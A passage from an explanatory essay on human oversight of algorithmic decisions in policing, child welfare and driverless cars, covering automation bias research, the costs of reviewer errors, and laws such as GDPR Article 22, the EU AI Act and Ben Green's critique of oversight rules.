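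The study compared wrong scores with the scores the model should have produced, not with each child's actual situation. Workers caught some, but not all, of the wrong scores caused by the malfunction. This doesn't show that they can improve on a model that works as designed.

Another study in the same county suggests that overrides can reduce a gap between groups as well as create one. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that if workers had followed the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The smaller gap isn't necessarily fairer, because workers may have narrowed it partly by not investigating cases where children needed protection. But in interviews, workers said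 they looked at the whole situation and tried to make up for the tool's limitations.

### Why a sergeant can't correct a patrol map

A sergeant who reviews a crime forecast knows things the software doesn't. She can remove a street from the forecast if the burglar who targeted it was arrested that morning. But she can't correct a bias in the underlying crime records this way.

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that North and South have equal crime, but police have recorded 60 crimes in North and 40 in South because they patrolled North more. Tonight's map marks six streets in North and four in South. Every marked street has had burglaries, so the sergeant finds nothing wrong with any of them. The mistake is the six-to-four split, and she could see it only if she knew how much crime the police had missed in South.

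She can't check the map against her own experience, because that experience comes from the same patrols. Her officers have spent more nights in North and brought back more stories about it, so a map full of streets in North will look right to her. The Dutch experiment suggests that she will trust the map more as a result. She can also only remove streets from the list, not add the ones in South that should be on it.

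The call workers in Allegheny County had a source of information that the fault hadn't affected. The police could get a similar source for violent crime. Jorgensen and colleagues point out that combining police data with hospital and ambulance records can identify places where violence persists. But an analyst would need months of such records to find out whether the map shows too little risk in South, and a sergeant has only a few hours before the shift.

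Scores for individuals have the same problem. Martínez Garay found signs that VioGén protects women born outside Spain less well than others, though the available data were too limited to be sure. An officer can't detect that pattern by interviewing one Moroccan woman. Detecting it requires comparing thousands of cases, and the ministry hasn't published the data outsiders would need to do so.

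## What makes human oversight work

The call workers in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores, while most of the judges who overrode an algorithm made worse decisions than it would have. Almost every reviewer corrects some errors and replaces some correct outputs with wrong ones. Whether review is worthwhile depends on how often each happens and how much harm it prevents or causes.

### Weighing errors by what they cost

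Suppose a system decides 10,000 cases and gets 200 wrong. A reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors, or 120, but wrongly overrides 3 per cent of the 9,800 correct outputs, or 294. The number of errors rises from 200 to 374, so by Huq's measure, which counts every error equally, the reviewer does more harm than good.

But one mistake can be much worse than another. Let M be the cost of an error that nobody corrects, W the cost of a wrong override and R the cost of reviewing one case. Review pays if

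120 × M > 294 × W + 10,000 × R

Leaving aside the effort it takes, review is worthwhile only when a missed error is at least 294 / 120 = 2.45 times as harmful as a wrong override. If the effort of reviewing a case counts for 1 per cent as much as the harm of a wrong override, the ratio has to be about 3.3.

The reviewer's record will look bad even when she is well worth having, because 71 per cent of her 414 overrides are mistakes. A police chief who judged her only by how often her overrides were right would probably tell her to stop, even if each error she caught mattered ten times as much as each one she made.

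### Stopping an arrest and starting one

When software recommends an arrest, an uncorrected error puts an innocent person in a cell, while a wrong override leaves a guilty person free, perhaps only until the detective finds better evidence. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If one uncorrected error is as bad as ten wrong overrides, the 120 errors the reviewer catches would justify up to 1,200 wrong overrides. She makes only 294, so the review is clearly worthwhile.

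She might instead have the opposite power, to order an arrest when the software recommends against one. If the software recommends leaving 10,000 people alone and is wrong about 200 of them, then with the same skill she catches 120 guilty people and arrests 294 innocent ones. Under Blackstone's ratio, which counts each innocent person arrested as heavily as ten guilty people left free, the benefit is 120 and the harm is 2,940.

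This favours a veto, which lets a person stop a harmful act but not start one. The detective could reject any candidate from a face search, but couldn't arrest a man who scored below the match threshold just because she thought he looked like the suspect. She could still arrest him on other evidence. Spain's rule that officers may raise a VioGén score but not lower it follows the same logic, because the harmful act there is leaving a woman without protection.

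A veto helps only where doing nothing does fairly little harm. If a man is likely to attack his partner tonight, leaving him free could be worse than a wrongful arrest, and the ratio could fall below 2.45. Reviewers may also use a veto more readily for some groups than for others, as Kentucky's judges did with their overrides, and a good average result would hide this.

### Automation bias

The calculation assumes that the reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors, but automation bias can make that share much lower. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20 per cent when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from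 82 to 46 per cent.

Automation bias leads people to make two kinds of error. In an omission error, they overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm. In a commission error, they follow a wrong output despite evidence against it, as the officer in Reno did when he arrested a man who had shown him a genuine driving licence.

One cause is that accepting an output saves work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes a description of people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The shortcut usually works. In the example above, the reviewer sees 49 correct outputs for every wrong one, so she learns that checking rarely finds an error.

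Rare errors are also harder to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did.

Reviewers may also be afraid to disagree with the system. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) that staff may worry about the consequences of overriding a system that turns out to be right, or feel unqualified to challenge it. The worry is reasonable if, as in the example, 71 per cent of their overrides are wrong.

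Looking for more evidence doesn't always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave people answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 and let them research the questions online. The participants became more confident in the answers, even when the answers were wrong. A likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. A detective who starts with a name from a facial recognition system may search in the same way.

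A reviewer who accepts nearly every output isn't necessarily biased, though. If 98 per cent of outputs are correct, and accepting a wrong one is as bad as rejecting a right one, a reviewer who can't tell them apart should accept them all.

### When people and software do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever performed better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

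Which of these results matters depends on whether the decision could be fully automated. If police may not arrest anyone on a face match alone, the software can't make the decision by itself, so the useful comparison is with an unaided detective. If an agency could automate a decision completely, it should worry more about the −0.23.

The average also hides a large difference. Where people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One of the pooled studies used the same set-up for different tasks, with these results:

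| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement. This complicates oversight, since organisations often buy software because it outperforms their staff.

Such staff can still help if they know something the software doesn't, as the Allegheny workers did. In one experiment, people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and concluded that people's own knowledge had probably contributed. Some of the gain could have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise deferring to the model.

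There are reasons not to assume that the pooled effect of −0.23 applies everywhere. Results varied enormously between experiments, and Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect. In over 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average effect was positive (g = 0.22), but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The pooled studies also scored performance by measures such as accuracy, which do not capture whether a decision was merciful.

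### Professionals who followed a biased model

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers prevent discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of an investment's proceeds to return to a lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well, including a "generic" model that used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, and a "fair" model that excluded gender and nationality.

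Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. Some decided alone, some had the fair model's advice and some had the generic model's. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave each characteristic. This group followed the generic model's advice as readily as the second group followed the fair model's.

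Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair model and became a preference for men with the generic model. The generic model also led to discrimination against Italians. The fair model didn't reduce bias by nationality.

But the professionals ignored much of the models' useful advice. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software. The professionals still absorbed the model's bias, as can happen when a weak influence always pushes in the same direction.

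The stakes were a few euros, and nobody met an applicant, so a real recruiter might take more care. But interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that care might not be enough. These professionals put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. They also complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right.

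### Four things a reviewer needs

Sterz and colleagues define effective oversight as oversight that reduces risk, and argue that the person doing it must meet four conditions. The cases in the last column come from policing and driving.

| Condition | What the person needs | A case where it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An action that really changes the outcome | A sergeant can remove streets from a patrol map but can't add the ones it wrongly leaves out |
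| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose a remedy | A judge signs a warrant without hearing about the evidence against a face match |
| Self-control | The ability to stay attentive and carry out a decision | A monitor watches a car that needs her once in eight weeks |
| Fitting intentions | A wish to reduce the risk | An officer welcomes a low score because it lets him close the case |

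They argue that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome, which is close to Matthias's view. People who oversee a system seem to judge their own part similarly. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash.

The four conditions help explain why a particular check failed. They don't establish that review does more good than harm, because a reviewer can have power, information, attention and good motives and still spoil more outputs than she corrects. The most demanding standard for oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is that the person and the system together perform better than either alone, which takes account of the mistakes that people add.

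They also distinguish checking individual outputs from "systemic oversight", in which people study many outputs over a longer period and can retrain or redesign the system. An analyst doing this could find that patrol maps neglect South.

### More suspicion or better judgement

A new procedure can make a reviewer better at telling errors from correct outputs, or just more likely to reject any output. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight with signal detection theory, which distinguishes these effects. The first is a change in sensitivity, and the second is a change in the criterion, which is how much evidence the reviewer requires before rejecting an output.

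Telling staff to be more sceptical can help them catch more errors, but it can also lead them to override many more correct outputs. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the reviewer in the example could catch about 80 per cent of errors instead of 60 just by becoming more suspicious, but she would then wrongly override about 10 per cent of correct outputs instead of 3. She would catch 40 more errors and wrongly override 686 more correct outputs, so the extra suspicion would be worthwhile only if a missed error did about 17 times as much harm as a wrong override.

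Explanations have mostly failed to improve human oversight. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, people didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

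Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) report a better result in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They asked 48 people without legal training to make parole decisions and sometimes showed them a chart of the AI's ethnic bias. With the chart, decisions were less biased by sex and ethnicity than when people decided alone, but the gain over AI advice without a chart was marginal. The chart may have made people more careful, but because its bias figures were randomly generated, the experiment can't show that it helped them recognise a biased recommendation.

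People are less likely to accept AI output blindly if they **judge the case before seeing the AI's output** or are prompted to reflect in other ways. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made people decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions this way than when they immediately got a suggestion with an explanation. But they gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so staff may try to avoid such designs.

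The benefit can come simply from making people more suspicious of the AI. Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional judgement were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether or not it was right. Recchia and colleagues instead showed people GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers, which improved their accuracy when the model was wrong but not overall. Leaving out the AI's recommendation may distort people's judgement less. According to *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), aids that help people test hypotheses leave their decision criterion about where it is without AI.

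In face matching, there is a fairly strong case for having analysts compare the faces before they see the software's score, because the score then can't influence their judgement.

**A second reviewer** can help a great deal if the two judge independently. The table applies the earlier figures to two equally skilled reviewers whose mistakes are unrelated.

| Who can override | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Cost ratio at which review pays |
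|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 120 | 294 | 2.45 |
| Two, only if both agree | 72 | 9 | 0.12 |
| Two, if either objects | 168 | 579 | 3.4 |

Requiring two reviewers to agree before overriding the AI reduces total mistakes from 200 to 137, even though the pair catch fewer errors than one reviewer would. Letting either reviewer override the AI alone is better once a missed error is more than about 5.9 times as harmful as a wrong override, not counting the reviewers' time. Under Blackstone's ratio of ten to one, either of two analysts should be able to stop an arrest.

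Real reviewers tend to find the same cases hard, so the true gain will be smaller, and it may vanish if they work side by side. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues (2000) found in *Automation Bias and Errors* that two-person crews in a flight simulation missed problems and followed wrong instructions as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong instructions but did not reduce how often they missed problems.

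**Planted errors** give reviewers practice at spotting mistakes they would otherwise rarely see. Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage. Wolfe and colleagues found that people detected rare targets better after short bursts of practice with many targets and full feedback. *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008) reports that participants who met wrong diagnoses from an automated aid while training in a simulated process plant checked its later advice more thoroughly than other participants did, though still not completely. Both results come from laboratories. A police force that planted false matches would also have to make sure that none led to a real arrest.

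**Lighter caseloads** have good indirect support. A review by Lyell and Coiera (2017), which Recchia and colleagues cite, found that mental workload makes automation bias worse. But no trial seems to have tested whether police reviewers catch more errors when their caseloads are reduced.

A small study suggests how people respond when they have too much to check. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave participants 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses.

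Software can help select those cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the system acts alone, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. Restricting people to such a set made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. The method would be dangerous for arrests, though, because nobody would check a false match if it were the only answer in the set.

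### Testing the reviewers

A police force can't use the cost calculation until it knows how many errors its own reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they wrongly change. It can measure both by planting cases with known answers among the real ones. If reviewers catch about 60 per cent of errors, the force needs roughly 90 planted errors to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. At an error rate of 2 per cent, it would take about 4,500 real cases to produce 90 errors, and many of those errors might never be discovered.

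The German economic research institute ZEW (2023) argues that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm. A police force would then have to change the review, improve the software or stop using the software for that decision.

Such tests work for face matches because the tester knows who is in each photograph. Testing is much harder when people dispute the right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of software that selects candidates for job interviews. The software's provider may set minimum selection rates for minority groups, but it is unclear whether a reviewer at the company using it has to accept that standard of fairness.

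## What the law requires of the human, and what it forbids outright

Most laws on human oversight require a person to take part in a decision, or to be able to, but don't require evidence that the person improves it. These laws differ mainly in how much the person must do.

### When a score is already the decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has restricted decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on people or affect them about as seriously. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, to give their own view and to contest the result.

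A German case made it harder to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A lender refused a woman a loan after getting a poor report on her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Case C-634/21* (2023), held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the refusal had counted as the decision, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

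Under the ruling, a decision still counts as automated if the score effectively determines the result, even when a person is at the end of the process. The court set no percentage threshold for this. It also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never complains.

Dutch judges have looked at what reviewers actually did. Uber had closed some drivers' accounts for suspected fraud and said its staff reviewed such cases. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

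The GDPR doesn't cover police investigations, but a separate EU directive puts similar limits on police and criminal courts. If judges applied the SCHUFA reasoning to that directive, Spain's VioGén would be an obvious candidate for those limits, since officers reportedly almost always left its risk level unchanged. Spain could still use the scores under a law with suitable safeguards. The SCHUFA case concerned lending, so it is unclear how far its reasoning applies to policing.

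Britain has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations can automate most significant decisions if they tell people and let them contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, which include face templates used to identify someone. A decision counts as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement", and whoever judges this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can define the phrase further by regulation.

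Police have their own version of these rules. They can withhold the safeguards when necessary, for example to protect an investigation, but a person must then reconsider the decision as soon as practicable. For someone police have already arrested, this could be too late to prevent most of the harm.

### Two people for a face match, unless police are exempt

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further by describing what the human must be able to do. It treats some systems as high-risk, including software that identifies people by their faces from a distance, and police tools that score someone's risk of becoming a crime victim.

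The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Another article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

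These abilities resemble the conditions for effective oversight in the previous section, but Article 14 does not guarantee the overseer enough time or a manageable caseload. Being aware of automation bias also does not prevent it.

Under an extra rule for face identification, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Either of them can therefore stop a false match, and the word "separately" suggests that they shouldn't judge it together.

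But EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities from the two-person check as disproportionate, even though their mistakes can get someone detained. Even exempt police may not make a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a search of recorded images. They also need approval from a judge or an administrative authority for some of these searches, but probably not for the detective's, because the Act exempts the first identification of a suspect from facts linked to the crime.

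None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most of the systems discussed here. Its preamble cites delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that lawmakers fast-tracked the change so that it would take effect before the old deadline. High-risk systems that public authorities already use have until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly before then.

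It is also unclear how anyone will check compliance with Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the face search has an override button and that analysts have attended a course. An experimenter would show the analysts known false matches and count how many they accepted. A force could easily pass the checklist inspection even if its analysts did badly in the experiment.

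Washington State's law on government face recognition took effect in July 2021. Agencies that use the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects must subject those decisions to "meaningful human review", which the law defines as review by trained people with the authority to change the decision. Agencies must also test the software under working conditions, publish a report on how they will use it and hold at least three community meetings before completing the report.

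Washington's police may not use a face match as the sole basis for probable cause, and prosecutors must tell defendants about the search before trial. Disclosure would help expose the kind of concealment alleged in Kentucky's Osorio case. The "sole basis" rule is weaker than Detroit's settlement, because a detective could satisfy it by adding a witness who picked the same man from a line-up. The definition of review is similarly weak, because a certified analyst with the power to reject matches would seem to meet it even if she accepted every false match.

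### Cars without a legal driver

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply directly to cars, which the EU regulates through vehicle approval. The newer laws on driverless cars instead reassign the driver's legal duties, mostly to a company.

| Place | The human's job | Who answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, since July 2021 | A "technical supervisor" approves unusual manoeuvres and can switch the car off | The vehicle's keeper, usually the operating company, pays for damage; the manufacturer must show that the car can drive safely |
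| United Kingdom, fully from late 2027 as planned | A "user-in-charge" takes over on request; if there isn't one, a licensed operator deals with problems | The company that obtained the car's authorisation |
| California, with new rules since July 2026 | Remote staff communicate with police and firefighters | The company that holds the permit |

German law gives the supervisor of an autonomous car a job that a person can plausibly do. She doesn't have to watch the car all the time. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself in a safe state, then propose a manoeuvre and send her the data she needs to assess it. The car must refuse any instruction that would endanger people. The law also forbids cars to choose between human lives based on personal characteristics, which made one of the ethics commission's rules a legal duty.

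This procedure wouldn't necessarily have prevented the school bus incident in Austin. The German supervisor becomes involved once the car detects that a rule prevents it from continuing. In Austin, the car stopped applying that rule because the agent gave it a wrong answer.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the user-in-charge from prosecution for how the car drives itself. She must be able to take over when the car gives her proper warning, but the car has to cope safely if she doesn't. This protection would prevent a company from selling a car as self-driving and then blaming its owner for looking away. It wouldn't have covered Rafaela Vasquez, because she was monitoring a test car that wasn't yet fit to drive unsupervised.

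The Act also requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard is higher than Waymo's benchmark of average drivers, but it may be hard to apply without crash figures for careful drivers.

In California, police used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic law. Since 1 July 2026 they have been able to send the company a notice of noncompliance, which it must forward to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours. The department can use the notice as evidence for restricting the company's permit, though the notice isn't a fine. The department can act quickly, as it did against Cruise in 2023. Companies also have two minutes to direct their cars away from an area that emergency services have closed.

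These laws make it less likely that one worker will take the blame for a whole system. A supervisor or remote agent can still be at fault for a careless answer, but that doesn't release the company from its own duties.

### Uses that no reviewer can make lawful

Some uses of AI are illegal in the EU no matter how well a person oversees them. The AI Act's prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, and penalties since 2 August 2025, according to Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. A company can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies such as the police.

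One prohibition covers software that predicts, based solely on profiling or personality assessment, whether a person will commit a crime. "Solely" describes what the prediction is based on, so having an officer sign off each score wouldn't make it lawful, but adding real evidence might. Freshfields explains that the ban excludes systems that support a human assessment based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime.

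The ban doesn't prohibit crime prediction in general, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red lines under the EU AI Act* points out. *Recital 42* excludes risk analysis that isn't based on profiling individuals, such as using known trafficking routes to predict where smugglers hide drugs. A patrol map based on past burglaries generally falls outside the ban for the same reason. A map based on Oakland's drug records could therefore still send police to the same neighbourhoods, even though a similar prediction about one resident might be illegal.

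Another prohibition stops police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, which reproduces the provision. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of certain serious crimes, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country must first pass a law allowing such use. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each use, though in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

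London's practice would be hard to fit within these limits. The Met compares everyone who passes its cameras with a watchlist of thousands, while the EU rules allow police to look only for specifically targeted people. Under those rules, police could search for a kidnapped child, but could not run an ongoing search for everyone with an outstanding warrant.

The Act classes searching recorded images as high-risk but does not ban it, so whether a search counts as live or recorded can determine whether it is legal. In March 2025 Hungary allowed police to use face recognition to identify people at banned Pride events. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the Act, but it was disputed whether comparing stills shortly after an event counts as live use. There appear to be no published fines against a police force under either prohibition.

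Some American governments have gone further. King County, which includes Seattle, banned its own agencies from using face recognition in 2021, although Washington's state law permits it.

Amnesty International wants a much wider ban on risk profiling, covering policing, migration and welfare. It made its case in a report of 11 June 2026, described in Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems*. Amnesty argues that the data needed to predict whether someone will commit a crime do not and cannot exist, so developers use proxies that reflect past discrimination. It says people flagged only by statistics then become real suspects. Amnesty also rejects predictions about places.

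Amnesty is right that no data can establish what one person will do, but a score can still sort people by risk, as VioGén's seems to. A ban that covered VioGén might leave some women with less protection. The case for a ban is stronger where a high score leads police to treat someone as a suspect, because a false alarm then harms the person wrongly flagged.

The British government plans to regulate police face recognition, not ban it. It has relied on general police powers, data protection law and each force's own policy, which the High Court found sufficient in the Met's case. In December 2025 it began consulting on a dedicated law, including how serious a crime should be before police can use the technology and who should authorise and oversee its use. Meanwhile, Computer Weekly reports that the Home Office's £140 million investment in PoliceAI includes money for 40 new live face recognition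 units.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Legislators often treat a human reviewer as the reason why a risky system is acceptable. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that this makes matters worse. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official papers from around the world, and sorted them by what they ask of the human:

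- Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, as the GDPR does.
- Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Ten of these concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require human input to be "meaningful". They suggest that the person must be free to disagree, understand the algorithm and consider all the relevant information.

Green objects first that most of the evidence suggests people can't do these jobs reliably, and second that the rules then legitimise systems that agencies shouldn't be using. Officials who would hesitate to buy an unreliable tool feel safe because somebody will check it, and that person takes the blame when something goes wrong.

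He illustrates this with Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit. The police chief blamed the detective's poor work and said, "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". Green replies that the chief and the suppliers were more responsible, because they had introduced a tool that the chief himself admitted was wrong 96 per cent of the time. A search that produces mostly strangers can still give a careful detective a useful lead, but with so many wrong matches it is unreasonable to rely on every detective being careful.

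Green's other main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences, and is useless if it changes none. The court could have avoided the contradiction by saying how much influence a score may have, but relying on "judicial discretion" left that question open.

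Better reviewers wouldn't satisfy him entirely. If officers caught every false match, critics would find it harder to argue that police shouldn't be scanning crowds at all.

Green proposes "institutional oversight" instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all. Some uses would be prohibited, and he thinks these should include police use of facial recognition. For other uses, the right arrangement would depend on how trustworthy the algorithm is and how much discretion the decision needs.

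| | Little discretion needed | Much discretion needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as research shows benefits | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people, with the algorithm used as far as research shows benefits |

If people and software are to work together, the agency would have to test the combination before adopting it. It would start with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use the system. After adoption it would keep monitoring them, for example by checking whether overrides differ by race. The public or an elected body would also have to approve the agency's written case. Green bases this on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission before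 they use surveillance technology.

The burden would be on the agency to prove that oversight works. Green found no policy that required tests of whether it does. The final AI Act requires public bodies to describe their oversight measures before using many high-risk systems, but not to show that the measures catch errors.

### A job description for the reviewer

Crootof and colleagues agree that legislators use humans carelessly, but focus on how to give them a workable role. They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator who notices that software is inflexible adds a flexible human and expects the strengths of both. But the combination has weaknesses of its own, such as a bored monitor or a rushed handover.

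Crootof and colleagues recommend that a law state what the human is there to do. An analyst who is there to catch false matches needs training in face comparison and shouldn't see the software's score first. An officer who is there to hear the suspect's side has to meet him and be free to let him go. If one person has both jobs, the law should say which comes first when they conflict. Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as an example of what to avoid. The final Article 14 lists what the overseer must be able to do, but still gives her only the general aim of reducing risks.

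They also want rules for the whole system of people and machines, and point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as examples. Regulators in these fields oversee equipment, staff and management together. American railway law, for instance, limits how long a train crew can work. An equivalent rule for face searches might cap the number of candidate lists an analyst reviews in a shift.

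In *Bridges* (2020), the UK Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had never tried to find out whether its software was biased by race or sex. The force pointed out that officers checked every match before acting. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, particularly in identification, and that the check didn't fulfil the force's legal duty to consider equality.

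Green's proposal has weaknesses too. A small police force may not be able to afford a thorough experiment, though several forces could share one. A public vote gives weak protection to a minority whom most voters are happy to see watched. His evidence is mostly about accuracy, so it doesn't show that a reviewer is useless when her only power is to stop an arrest.

His default of keeping decisions with people until tests support the software isn't neutral either. It makes sense for a face search that could put an innocent man in jail. But for a tool that might identify a woman in danger, a fair test would have to measure both the tool's errors and how many such women officers miss without it.
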